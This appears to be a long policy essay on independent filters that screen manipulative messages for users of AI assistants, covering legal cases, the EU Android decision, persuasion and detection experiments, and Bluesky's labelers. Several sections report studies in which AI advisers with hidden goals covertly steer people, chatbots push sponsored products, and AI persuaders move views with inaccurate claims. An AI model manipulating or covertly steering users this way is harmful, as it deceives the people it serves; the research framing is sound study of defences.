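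OpenAI can also change the ranking. In September 2025 it renamed the top level and placed it above its own system messages, which had been equal to it. The description here follows the October 2025 text, which OpenAI revised in December 2025 and August 2026. Its notes on those revisions mostly concern teenagers, false premises and the model's limits, and mention no change to the levels. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, describes the same division between a small set of fixed rules and a larger set of adjustable defaults.

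Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, published a new constitution for it in January 2026 that relies more on judgment and less on ranked rules. The constitution still gives Anthropic the most trust, then the businesses that deploy Claude, then users. Users can ask for harsher feedback or cruder language, for example, but businesses can narrow or widen what their users may adjust. No one can lift a short list of prohibitions, such as the one on helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties.

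Anthropic also gives users some protections that a business can't remove. Claude should tell people what it cannot help with so they can look elsewhere, and it should not deceive them or manipulate them against their interests. When it informs or advises someone, it should give Anthropic's interests no special weight. By default, it should present the main views on contested political questions evenly, though a business may change that within limits.

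Under that constitution, a business could not use Claude to deceive the cooperative member about the roof. But Anthropic's training still shapes what Claude treats as a balanced account of the garden dispute, and no setting gives her access to that standard.

### What Twitter and Chrome did to filters

Tracy Chou, a software engineer who received constant harassment on Twitter, built a tool called Block Party. Twitter let her block someone who sent her a death threat, but offered no easy way to block everyone who had liked or retweeted it. Block Party did this through Twitter's API. After Elon Musk bought Twitter, he sharply raised the price of API access, and many research projects and start-ups that depended on it closed. Block Party survived by changing what it does. Zuckerman and Brickman report that instead of making its own blocking decisions, it now scans a person's settings on several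 platforms and recommends safer ones from the options those platforms offer.

Block Together, an earlier volunteer project for sharing lists of blocked accounts, depended on the same kind of access and closed before Musk arrived. The price rise applied to everyone who used the API, so it was not aimed at filters. Anyone planning to supply a filter to an AI assistant faces the same risk, because the host can end the business with a decision that has nothing to do with filters.

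Hosts have serious reasons for limiting access. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, a personality quiz used Facebook's API to collect data on 87 million people, most of whom had never taken the quiz but were friends of people who had. The quiz's maker passed the data to a political consultancy, and Facebook then cut back what outside software could reach. Email poses the same problem, because a filter that reads the cooperative member's mail also reads what her neighbours wrote to her, and they did not choose the filter. Zuckerman and Brickman accept that Facebook's reasons were understandable, but argue that platforms now often assume bad intent from all outside developers.

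Google gave similar reasons for changing how extensions work in Chrome. Under the old system, Manifest V2, an ad blocker could pause each request a web page made, examine it with its own code and cancel it. Under Manifest V3, the extension gives Chrome a list of rules in advance and Chrome applies them. Google announced the plan in 2018 and finished removing the old system in 2025. It argued that the change would make browsing faster and limit how much private traffic extensions could see. In 2019 it said that 42% of malicious extensions used the old interface.

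Google also earns most of its money from advertising, so many people doubted its motives. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected that extensions could still watch traffic under the new system and had lost only the ability to block it with their own code. That objection weakens the privacy argument but not the one about speed. Google did raise its original limit of 30,000 rules after the makers of ad blockers complained.

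The damage seems to have been smaller than they feared. In 2025, Karlo Lukic and Lazaros Papadopoulos of Goethe University Frankfurt compared old and new versions of four popular ad blockers on samples of websites and found no statistically significant reduction in ad or tracker blocking. But a list of rules suits ad blocking because many ads come from known addresses. The neighbour's email comes from an address nobody has seen before, and only a program that reads the email can tell whether it is manipulative. If an assistant's host let outside filters supply rules but not run their own code on each message, it could make a manipulation filter nearly useless while ad blockers kept working well.

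With Manifest V3, Google stopped people from installing extensions on their own computers that use their own code to pause and cancel requests. Employers can still use such extensions if the organisation's administrator installs them. This exception is relevant to Lessig's old complaint about who installs a filter.

### Suing the filter

American law protects the makers of filters better than it protects their access to platforms. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act is best known for shielding websites from liability for their users' posts, but clause 230(c)(2)(B) also shields companies that give others "the technical means to restrict access" to objectionable material.

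The first important ruling on this clause came in 2009, after Zango sued Kaspersky for blocking its advertising software as potentially harmful. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, held that the clause protected Kaspersky. Judge Raymond Fisher agreed with the result but worried about how far the immunity could reach. He imagined a company whose browser quietly removed search results that criticised it or favoured its rivals, and which claimed immunity because it considered those results "otherwise objectionable". An AI assistant's developer could slant a filter in the same way.

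In 2019 the same court limited this protection in a case against Malwarebytes, which had begun to flag programs from a competitor, Enigma Software, as potentially unwanted. The court held that the clause does not protect a company that blocks a rival's product for anticompetitive reasons. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2020. In a further appeal in 2023, the Ninth Circuit held that a security company that calls a competitor's software "malicious" and a "threat" may be stating facts, which the competitor can challenge as false advertising. A filter supplier that labels a rival's messages "manipulative" might face a similar claim.

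These remain the leading rulings, and neither involved a language model. A filter that blocks or flags messages inside an assistant fits the clause's wording quite well, so the consumer association would have a good defence if the builder sued it for holding back his emails. But an assistant that rewrites an email, for example by summarising it, does more than restrict access to it, so a court might well decide that the clause does not cover the summary.

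The clause offers the cooperative member little help against the host, because it protects a filter's maker from lawsuits but doesn't oblige anyone to let the filter connect. It also protects the developer's own filter. The exception in *Enigma* covers blocking competitors, and it would not obviously apply to a developer that screened out one side of a political argument.

### Tools that connect without permission

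Zuckerman has tried to use Section 230 to win stronger legal protection for user tools. His lab is recreating Unfollow Everything, Louis Barclay's tool that automated unfollowing people on Facebook, and he asked a federal court to protect it from Meta, Facebook's owner. He and Brickman rely on the law's opening policy statement, which favours technologies that give users the greatest control over the information they receive. The court invited him to resume the case once he had working code, and the case still stood there when their article appeared in December 2025. Zuckerman and Brickman concede that even a victory would not stop Meta from obscuring its code or declining to offer a suitable API.

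Perplexity makes Comet, a browser with a built-in AI assistant that can buy things for its user. Amazon said that Perplexity's AI products had no permission to use the Amazon store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to add an identifier that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law.

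On March 9, 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to stop its assistant from using Amazon's site. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports the court's reasoning that the assistant needed Amazon's permission regardless of what Amazon's customers had allowed. The Ninth Circuit overturned the order on August 4 because of how the assistant works, according to the opinion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, so the court found that the user, not Perplexity, was likely "accessing" Amazon.

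That reasoning would help a filter that runs on the cooperative member's computer and reads her screen. It would help less if the association logged in to her mail from its own servers. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit ruled against Power.com, which kept accessing Facebook from its own machines, with users' permission, after Facebook had told it to stop.

The court also confined its judgment to the facts before it and left open whether AI agents might be liable in other ways, according to Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction*. On August 18 Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to EcomCrew's *Perplexity Just Won the Appeal Amazon's Court Order Was Waiting On*. The ruling concerns an injunction against Perplexity and does not require Amazon to make its site easy for an assistant to use.

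A screening tool that reads the screen can check only what the host lets the user see, after the host has blocked, ranked and summarised content. It could warn the cooperative member about the neighbour's email, but it could not find a reply from the board that the host's filter had withheld.

### Opening Android to rival assistants

The European Union has gone furthest towards making a host cooperate. Article 6(7) of its Digital Markets Act requires Google to give other companies free and effective access to the Android features available to Google's own services. The European Commission began to specify what this means for AI in January 2026 and adopted its decision on July 16. About 60% of mobile users in Europe have Android devices, according to the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* (Alphabet is Google's parent company).

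The decision covers 11 features, including several of the controls described above. A user will be able to summon a rival assistant with the home button or a wake word. With her consent, the rival will be able to read the screen, act inside other apps, run in the background and use data that those apps have chosen to share. Google must also open some of its own apps, including Gmail and Messages, to rivals through the operating system. It can't require a rival to be the default assistant first, or make the option hard to find in cumbersome settings.

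Google must have most of this working by August 1, 2027, but it has until August 2028 to let users run several assistants at once, each with its own wake word. When it announced the decision, the European Commission (2026) explained that the proceedings do not themselves provide for fines.

For five of the features, including screen automation and access to other apps' data, Google may exclude services that don't meet privacy, security and integrity standards. The Commission reasonably justifies this on the grounds that these features are sensitive, since a hijacked assistant that can operate a banking app is more dangerous than a bad browser extension. Google must accept applications from May 2027 and have them assessed within four weeks. Independent bodies will share the certification work.

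*Keeping the Gate* (2026), an analysis on Wolters Kluwer's legal blog, objects that the decision gives Google too much control over this process. Google approves the independent certifiers, can revoke certificates and appoints the body that hears appeals. It may temporarily suspend a rival if it has "a consistent body of evidence" of practices that could cause users immediate harm, but the decision does not define how strong that evidence must be. The analysis also points out that the Commission insisted in an earlier decision about Apple that the platform must not decide which outsiders benefit. The Commission evidently judged the risks to be different in the Android case, and as a result Google can delay or suspend its own competitors.

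The decision lets Europeans replace Gemini on their phones or run another assistant beside it, but it doesn't open Gemini itself to outside filters. Gemini will still summarise their mail with Google's filter and Google's model. The Digital Markets Act mentions virtual assistants as well as operating systems, so the Commission might one day apply the same duty to an assistant, but this decision applies only to Android. Alphabet asked the EU's General Court on September 28, 2026 to annul all or part of it, according to the tracking service Digital Policy Alert, which still lists the decision as in force.

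These rights are also a poor fit for a consumer association. To be certified as an AI assistant, a service must have "advanced reasoning capabilities" that let it interpret what a user wants and act on it autonomously. A program that only scores emails for manipulation might fail that test and have to apply through a separate route for other services. Building a complete assistant would be a surer way to qualify, but it would make the association a developer with its own filter.

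## Can an independent filter catch manipulation as well as the developer's own?

To filter the cooperative member's mail well, the consumer association needs both access to the mail and a model that can recognise manipulation. It almost certainly can't afford to train a model that matches the leading developers' models. How much that matters depends on whether catching a manipulative message takes as much skill as writing one.

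### The parity argument

Christiano thinks that detecting manipulation takes about the same skill as manipulating someone. In the clearest case, an attacker's model drafts a thousand emails about the garden, predicts how the member would react to each, and sends the one most likely to get her signature. A defender with an equally good model can predict her reaction to the email that arrives, and warn her if she is likely to sign out of panic. The defender doesn't have to work out who the sender is or whether he means well.

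The argument assumes that the defender's model is about as capable as the attacker's and knows as much. A sender who knows that the engineer's report doesn't exist can foresee a mistake that the filter can't. The filter also needs a standard for which reasons the recipient would endorse, and Christiano admitted that nobody has defined the ideal deliberation that would supply one. The defender must also guard against every kind of attack, because the attacker needs only one that works. Christiano called this the big caveat, though he thought that defenders had some structural advantages too.

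Wei Dai responded with an attack that is harder to filter. Someone has their AI talk to Christiano in their name, perhaps for years, to convert him to some ideology without triggering his filter. Each message reads like ordinary conversation about philosophy or ethics. The conversation may well contain a false philosophical claim, but neither Christiano nor his filter can find the error because nobody knows which kinds of reasoning reliably lead to the truth in philosophy. Better prediction doesn't solve this, because a filter could accurately predict that Christiano will change his mind and still be unable to determine whether he should.

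Dai also considered a filter that learns what a friend would naturally say and flags anything unusual as a sign that someone has manipulated the friend. He thought this filter would make a person who had honestly changed her mind look compromised, and that her own assistant might advise her to keep quiet about it. Moral and philosophical progress would then depend on what filters predicted people would think.

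Christiano replied that a filter should examine the whole series of messages. He pictured an attacker who drafts several plausible remarks each time and always sends the one that pushes hardest towards his conclusion. Suppose half of an honest speaker's remarks would favour that conclusion, and the attacker chooses from three drafts. At least one draft will favour it seven times out of eight, so he can send about nine favourable remarks out of ten. An honest speaker would favour the conclusion that often in only about one in a hundred conversations of that length. By the tenth remark, a filter's count of favourable remarks would therefore give good grounds for suspicion, even if no single remark was odd.

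But the count is useful only if honest remarks are known to split evenly. If the evidence strongly supports the conclusion, an honest speaker will favour it nine times out of ten too. Christiano conceded that the attacker has an advantage here, because only the attacker sees the rejected drafts. He thought this could only happen when the right answer depends on things other people know but the reader and her AI don't, or when she has reason to defer to other people's thinking. He also hoped that people could postpone the hardest moral questions until the dangerous period was over.

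The cooperative member can't postpone Friday's vote, but her problem is easier than Dai's because an engineer can inspect a roof. Dai's example is most worrying for moral and political persuasion, which is also where a developer's slant would do the most harm. But the example gives little reason to prefer the developer's filter, because the developer doesn't know how to settle philosophical questions either.

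### Independence or competence

If Christiano is right that the defender needs parity, the association has an awkward choice of models. It could run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own machines. No developer could then read the mail, change the model or cut off the service, but the model might be weaker than the persuader's. Or it could rent a leading closed model. If that model comes from the company that built the member's assistant, she is relying on the company to check itself. Renting from a rival is better, since a rival has no reason to hide another firm's slant. But the two firms might still want the same thing in a dispute over AI regulation, and filters built on the same model would tend to share its errors.

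Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, has estimated how far open models trail closed ones on an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open model and looked for the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model had to score strictly higher to count as having caught up. The average difference in score was about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

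The real lag is probably longer. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their makers tune them harder to the public ones, and that the leading closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The lag also varies by subject. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. That figure matters to a filter supplier because filters constantly process hostile text, some of it written to hijack them.

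None of these numbers measures skill at detecting manipulation, and a six-month lag doesn't by itself make a filter ineffective. A scammer who writes with an open model has no advantage over a filter that runs the same one. The association is at a disadvantage against a rich campaign that rents the best closed model, and at a greater one against a developer using an unreleased model. The "guardian angel" that imitates its user has the same weakness, since it too must keep up with attackers.

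### How strong the persuaders are

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked participants to rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with an AI or a human. The AI moved their ratings 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours on research and stood to win cash prizes.

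Most of the AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The more checkable claims a persuader made, the more participants' views shifted, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Participants rarely noticed the difference. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had made things up, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

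This study tested persuasion, not detection, but it suggests some defences that don't require parity. A filter could count the claims in a long message and check each one against the web, as the researchers' software did. It could also shorten the message. Neither would be enough alone, because the slowed-down AI still moved people about ten points, and a persuader can do a lot with true claims that all favour one side. The shortened version could also be slanted, as any summary can.

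When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That later decline does little to protect someone who votes within days of being persuaded.

### Can a model foresee the effect?

Christiano's argument depends on a model's ability to predict how a message will affect its reader. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested this fairly directly in *The Hidden Puppet Master*. They had 1,035 people ask OpenAI's GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations the model had a hidden aim, either harmful or benign. Participants rated a related belief before and after the conversation. The researchers then gave four models the transcript and the first rating, and asked them to predict the second.

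The predicted changes correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46. GPT-4o did best, and Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, came close at 0.44. On average, the predictions were off by 14 to 17 points on a 100-point scale. So GPT-4o could only roughly predict the effects of its own conversations. Having a model predict its own effects is about as close as an experiment can get to Christiano's case of equal capability. All four models are now old, and newer ones may predict better.

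Weak foresight doesn't refute the parity argument, since an attacker with the same model predicts just as poorly. But it hurts the attacker less, because he can send the email about the roof to 4,000 households and do well if it works on average, while the filter has to decide about each reader.

The models did not consistently predict better when they also had each participant's demographics and personality scores. An outside supplier, such as an association that knows little about its members, may therefore be at less of a disadvantage than expected, although a short questionnaire provides much less information than the years of mail and chats that a developer might hold.

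Shen and colleagues also tested four earlier methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion on the same conversations. Almost none of the scores were related to how far beliefs moved. The best, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.14. A supplier therefore can't assume that the messages its software scores highest change minds the most. The researchers don't conclude that such detectors are useless, since it may be worth knowing that a message contains a manipulative tactic whether or not it works.

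Detectors also make many mistakes. Asif (2025) tested models including GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and LLaMA-3-70B on recognising manipulative AI output in *DarkPatterns-LLM*, and reported scores between 65.2% and 89.7%. The models were consistently weak at recognising material that undermines a person's autonomy, which is close to what a manipulation filter is meant to catch.

### Warnings from a weaker model

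To be useful, a filter only has to catch more manipulation than people notice without it, which is very little. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, a 2026 experiment with 2,012 participants, chatbots steered shoppers towards sponsored products. Only 22.3% of those whose chatbot did this covertly thought it was biased at all, and their accuracy at detecting the steering was 17.9% on a combined measure.

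The best evidence that a weaker model can help comes from *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026). In its experiment, 120 people made four decisions with an AI adviser: whom to hire, which fund to invest in, which strategy to pitch to a board, and whether to give a coding assistant access to their files. In two of the four, the adviser had a hidden goal, such as selling the fund with the highest fee. The experiment also tested a second model, the "warden", which read the conversation and could send the user private advice. The warden could not block anything or read the adviser's private reasoning. The adviser ran on Google's Gemini 3 Flash and the warden on the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash.

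The adviser succeeded 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The warden helped least with hiring, where the drop was 19 points and not statistically significant. In simulations where language models also played the users, even wardens much weaker than the adviser cut its success rate by 21.2 points on average.

So a useful warning doesn't seem to require parity. One likely reason is that the participants had the facts in front of them, including the candidates' profiles and the funds' odds. The warden only had to make the user suspicious enough to look again, not win an argument with the adviser. That would also work for the neighbour's email, because the member can call the board, but a warden still couldn't reveal an email that the host had withheld. These advisers also had to win over the user while staying in character, but Dai's attacker is a tougher opponent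 because it tries not to set off the filter as well.

When the adviser was honest, users with a warden made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often than users without one. In the hiring task, the warden too often misclassified ordinary discussion of the candidates' trade-offs as steering. In the investment task, it made cautious people more cautious and treated honest advice about expected returns as possible manipulation.

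That drawback matters more outside the laboratory, because half the advisers in the experiment were dishonest, while most real conversations are not manipulative. If 100 conversations in 1,000 were manipulative, a warden with these results would prevent 35 bad decisions and spoil about 77 good ones. The two numbers would be equal only if about one conversation in five were manipulative. This count somewhat understates the warden's value, since being defrauded is usually worse than missing an opportunity, and people who refused the honest coding assistant access to a folder tended to offer something narrower, such as a single file. But a filter that warns about everything will do harm, and a supplier who advertises only its catch rate leaves that harm out.

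The wording and timing of a warning matter too. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser tool that uses an open-weight model to check for five kinds of manipulation, such as flattery and favouring a brand. In a test with 150 people, those without the tool followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. A simple warning at the right moment reduced this to 53.7%. When the tool also made people type a response, the figure was 63.0%, not significantly lower than without the tool. Briefing people beforehand had no significant effect either, though with about 30 people in each group the experiment could easily have missed a modest one.

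Four in five participants never flagged a manipulative message themselves. The successful warning changed what people did but didn't make them noticeably better at spotting manipulation, so they would probably need the tool next time.

An even simpler defence uses no detector. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that telling people an AI might have motives to persuade or manipulate them cut political persuasion by about half. The warning did not significantly reduce their trust in generative AI generally. Any consumer association could print it on a leaflet. But people can't tell from the warning which AI is manipulating them, so it may also make them resist an honest one, a possibility the researchers say needs further study.

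### Filters that learn from the user or rewrite the text

Gajewska, Wawer and colleagues (2026), in *Who Decides What Is Harmful?*, built a hate speech filter that adapts to each user's idea of harm. It was up to 32% more accurate than versions without personal settings. The filter starts everyone at the population's median thresholds and adjusts them as the user flags posts. If a new user has a threshold of 0.5 for insults and flags a post that scores 0.3, the threshold drops to about 0.44, which makes the filter stricter. If she doesn't flag a post that scores well above her threshold, the filter becomes more tolerant.

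This makes sense for hate speech, because a person knows when a post has offended her, but it could backfire badly for manipulation. She wouldn't flag the most successful manipulative messages because she wouldn't notice them, and each one she missed would teach the filter to let similar messages through. Most participants in the *AI Watchdog* test flagged nothing, so their responses would have trained such a filter to catch very little.

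Rewriting avoids the choice between hiding a message and showing it whole. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?*, built a browser extension that lets people describe in ordinary language what they want to avoid. It blurs, redraws or rewrites only that part of a post and marks what it has changed. For example, someone recovering from an eating disorder can see a photo of friends at dinner with the food obscured. In two user studies, people felt safer and more in control, and could take part in communities they had avoided. But the extension deals with distress, and again the user is the best judge of what distresses her.

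*Proactive Defense* (2025) applies rewriting to persuasion. One program lists the fallacies in a text, and another rewrites the text to correct them while keeping all of its information. The second program is instructed to return only the new text. In the neighbour's email, "every member will owe thousands by spring" might become "the sender expects members to face some costs". That is calmer and perhaps more accurate, but the member loses the best clue that the sender was trying to frighten her, and she can't tell which words are his.

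A filter that rewrites therefore has to be more capable than one that warns, and its user has to trust it more. She can ignore a wrong warning, but she is unlikely to notice a wrong rewrite unless the filter marks its changes and lets her open the original with one click.

### Which jobs need a leading model

Known fraud is the easiest to catch because the filter has something to match, such as an address that others have reported, a bank account known from earlier fraud, or a script that thousands of people have already received. A good supply of reports matters more here than a capable model, and an outside supplier's main disadvantage is that the host may not share its reports. A small model should also be able to produce the label on the neighbour's email, since everything the label mentions is in the text.

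Checking factual claims and comparing a summary with the original messages are harder, but the model still has something definite to work from. An open model a few months behind the best would probably be good enough for much of this. The warden experiments suggest that such a model would also be good enough to catch attempts to steer a user towards a bad choice when she can check the facts herself.

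An independent filter most needs to match the developer's own when the manipulation consists of selecting which true things to say, or when it builds up over months. The filter then has to predict a gradual effect on a particular person and judge whether she would object to it. Even GPT-4o was poor at predicting the effect of a single conversation.

The association could use its own small model to read everything and settle the easy cases, and send the few difficult messages to leading models from two rival developers. This would be cheaper than renting a leading model for all the mail, and no single developer could decide the outcome unnoticed. But the association would still depend on large developers for the subtle political and moral cases, where their slant would be hardest to spot.

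## What happened on Bluesky, where users can choose their filters?

Bluesky is a social network like Twitter where users can choose other people's software to select and label what they see. It introduced custom feeds, which anyone can build, in 2023 and opened labeling to outsiders in 2024. It had 41.41 million users by the end of 2025, according to its January 2026 transparency report (Bluesky, 2026). *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (Zhou, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes Bluesky's custom feeds as the first large-scale trial of middleware for recommending posts.

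Two years before Bluesky introduced custom feeds, Daphne Keller's *Making Middleware Work* (2021) set out what such a trial would need to show. Keller, a Stanford scholar and former Google lawyer, liked Fukuyama's proposal but thought its supporters had four problems to solve: whether outsiders could process a platform's data well enough to compete with it, how they would earn money, who would pay for judging so much content, and what would happen to the private posts of a user's friends, who had never agreed to let an outsider read them.

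She had in mind a failed project of the Internet Content Rating Association (ICRA), which had hoped to let people choose among trusted curators. A user might take a block list from their church, or block most sexual content but keep the health pages that Planned Parenthood vouched for. The project failed in the early 2000s because no curators came forward. The work was hard and thankless, and ICRA gave curators no way to make money from it.

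### From a post to the screen

Suppose the man who emailed the cooperative member about the unsafe roof makes the same claims in a Bluesky post. A personal data server stores his post. A relay combines new posts from all such servers into one public stream, the "firehose". The consumer association runs a labeler that reads the stream, finds his post and publishes the label "unnamed expert" for it. An index called the AppView picks up the label and sends it to the member's app along with the post.

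The app then applies the setting she has chosen for that label. "Hide" removes the post from her feeds, "warn" puts a notice in front of it, and "ignore" leaves it in view with only a badge (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026, *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*). The labeler suggests a default, which she can change. She can subscribe to several labelers, and when she reports a post, she chooses which of them receives the report. Her subscriptions are not public, though Bluesky acknowledged when it launched the system that whoever runs her data server or the AppView can infer them.

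A custom feed reads the same firehose but selects posts instead of marking them. Its software returns a list of post addresses, and the app displays the posts in that order. Most feeds match keywords, so a gardening feed shows any post that contains the right word, hashtag or emoji.

### What no user can switch off

Bluesky builds its own labeler into its app, and outside labelers can only add to it. Users can choose how the app treats many of Bluesky's labels, such as those for sexual or violent images. But *Bluesky and the AT Protocol* (Kleppmann, Frazee and colleagues, 2024) notes that some filters apply whatever the user prefers. In this arrangement, an outside labeler advises the user while the developer's own filter keeps running.

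Bluesky also removes some posts and accounts for everyone. *Open or Blocked Skies?* (Sokoto, Balduf and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had taken down 950,404 accounts, about 3% of the total, by April 2025. The news site Aftermath reported that Bluesky had removed posts about the death of conservative activist Charlie Kirk. One journalist received a warning email and lost a post that no choice of labeler could have kept visible in Bluesky's app.

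Governments also have some influence over filtering. Bluesky runs labelers for Germany, India, Turkey, Russia and Brazil to comply with national legal demands. The app applies a country's labeler when someone connects from there, and users cannot adjust it. These labelers have issued few labels so far. Singh and colleagues found 68 from the German one, 31 from the Turkish, 16 from the Brazilian and none from the other two.

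The default service also misses many harmful posts. Singh and colleagues checked 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labeled in 2025 and agreed with 83.7% of the labels. In 1,000 random posts, however, they found 4.5 times as many harmful ones as Bluesky had labeled. They judged the posts themselves and may define harm more broadly than Bluesky does. The random sample probably contained few harmful posts, so the multiple is rough. Still, it suggests that Bluesky leaves many harmful posts for outside labelers to catch.

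### Most feeds have almost no audience

Zhou and colleagues interviewed 24 people who make custom feeds and two developers of the tools for making them. They also collected data on 88,302 feeds by 41,955 creators. Bluesky doesn't show who has viewed or pinned a feed, so the researchers treated the people who had liked it as its subscribers. By that measure, the median feed had 3 subscribers and the mean was 26.9. Only 121 feeds had more than 1,000, and the largest had 50,757.

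The typical feed is probably even smaller. About 39,000 of the feeds had no likes, and the mean of 26.9 fits the total of 1,319,921 likes only if it excludes them. Even if every like came from a different account, at most 4% of the 33.2 million accounts in the data had liked any feed. Actual use may be higher, since people can read a feed without liking it.

The creators mostly blamed poor discovery. Several said that new users don't know custom feeds exist. One complained that a new account sees the same top feeds as two years earlier, all in English and often about the United States. Bluesky controls that list, just as an assistant's host would control which filters its customers see first. But the researchers didn't interview ordinary users, so we can't tell from their study whether people are unaware of the feeds or are content without them.

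Many feeds also run unattended. Some creators described their approach as "set it and forget it", and in 67.5% of feeds the creator had written none of the recent posts. A neglected gardening feed still finds posts about gardening, but a neglected manipulation filter would get steadily worse as manipulators learned what it misses.

### Labelers and block lists

Labelers are closer to protective filters than feeds are. Balduf, Sokoto and colleagues (2024), in *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky*, found 62 labelers soon after Bluesky opened the system. Of these, 46 worked and 36 had issued at least one label. A year later, Sokoto and colleagues counted 307 active labelers. Outside labelers had issued 34.5 million labels and Bluesky 12.3 million, so Bluesky's share was about 26%, up from 11.3% in April 2024.

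These shares make outside labelers look more influential than they are. The app applies Bluesky's own labels to every user by default, while an outside labeler's labels affect only its subscribers. An automated labeler can also produce many labels that few people see. XBlock, for example, labels screenshots from other social networks so that users can hide them.

Because subscriptions are private, the best public clue to a labeler's popularity is again its likes. The most popular labeler on a November 2024 list, copied by the software index Ecosyste.ms, had 29,859 likes. It assigns users a character class from tabletop role-playing games, and according to its description, they find out which class by liking it. A labeler that identifies AI-generated images had 9,161 likes. Bluesky ended that year with 25.94 million users.

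Some of the teams that took on harder work soon stopped. In June 2024 the two biggest labelers devoted to content moderation closed, according to the newsletter *Last Month in Bluesky* (2024). One was Aegis, whose volunteers served mainly LGBTQIA+ and marginalized users. It had recently received one of the small grants announced in Bluesky's *Labeling Services Microgrants*. Users accused its moderators of mislabeling posts and bad behavior, and the team concluded that it had lost too much of the community's trust to continue. IFTAS, a non-profit that supports volunteer moderators, later discontinued its Bluesky labeler and several other services after running short of funding.

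Other groups have lasted longer. Blacksky, a community of mainly Black users, runs its own feeds and moderation service. Members can report harassers confidentially, and Blacksky can block reported accounts from loading its feeds.

People also protect themselves with block lists. Anyone can publish a list of accounts, and subscribers then block everyone on it, including accounts that the owner adds later. Sokoto and colleagues found 39,589 lists, more than half of which had no subscribers. Only 2.52% of users, roughly 860,000 people, subscribed to any, whereas 12.6% had blocked at least one account by hand.

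The 100 most popular lists, created by 79 people, accounted for 66.3% of subscribers, so a mistake by one of those people can affect many users. Nearly a third of the accounts on block lists had never posted anything, and some of those were on lists meant to stop spam.

Of the accounts that Bluesky took down, 61.5% had been blocked by individual users or appeared on a list with subscribers. Outsiders can plausibly spot many bad accounts, then, but the figure doesn't show how often they are right, since users also blocked millions of accounts that Bluesky left alone.

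### How Bluesky answers Keller

Bluesky offers a fairly encouraging answer to Keller's question about feasibility. One creator interviewed by Zhou and colleagues had built a feed from scratch that at times had to serve a million people at once. As the researchers were finishing their paper, "For You", a personalized feed published from a user's own account, became the most liked custom feed on Bluesky. At least on a network of this size, platforms seem to have been wrong when they told Fukuyama that only they could sort so much material fast enough.

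Zhou and colleagues are less pleased by the success of "For You", because the favourite feed on an open system works much like the centralized feeds that system was supposed to replace. Anyone who hoped that choice would change people's tastes has reason to be disappointed. For protective screening, it matters more that people who want the same kind of service can now get it from someone other than the platform.

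Outside feeds also need the same data as Bluesky's own feed to serve users equally well. For years Bluesky could see which posts people clicked on and viewed, and used this to improve its Discover feed, while outside creators had to guess users' interests from public likes. Bluesky recently began sending feed developers the same detailed data. The creator of a personalized feed said this finally allowed "real recommendation work". Few other creators can use the data, because only three of the 24 had built their own systems, and some of the rest were unsure how their keyword filters worked.

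Most creators relied on a few outside tools. Balduf and colleagues found that one of these, SkyFeed, hosted 85.86% of all feeds in 2024. SkyFeed may have become less dominant since then. In the interviews, more creators used its rival Graze, though 24 people are too few to establish a trend.

Bluesky has no good way for creators to earn revenue. Most are unpaid hobbyists, and some ask for donations just to cover a tool's subscription fee. The best-paid creator in the interviews runs one of the network's largest news feeds. He approves every advertisement himself and keeps them to about 2% of posts. He estimates his income at $2,000 to $3,000 over a year and gives away about half of it.

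The tools have a bigger problem, because their costs rise with use. One developer, whose free tool hosts thousands of feeds, had about 150 sponsors and once received $1,000 from Bluesky. This money covered most of the server bills until traffic surged around the American elections. He was considering working on the project full-time, which would mean finding a salary as well. A manipulation filter that runs a language model on every message would cost much more per user than keyword matching, so donations could hardly sustain it if it became popular.

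Keller had suggested that curators could share some of the work of judging content. Someone would translate a viral song or explain militant slang once and enter it in a common database, and each service would decide what to do about the post. Bluesky's labels work a little like this. A creator can connect a feed to someone else's labeler and exclude whatever it marks as spam or AI-generated imagery, without checking each post again. But Keller also warned that sharing could spread one organisation's opinions along with its facts. If 50 filters rely on the same labeler to identify manipulative posts, a user who switches between them gains very little.

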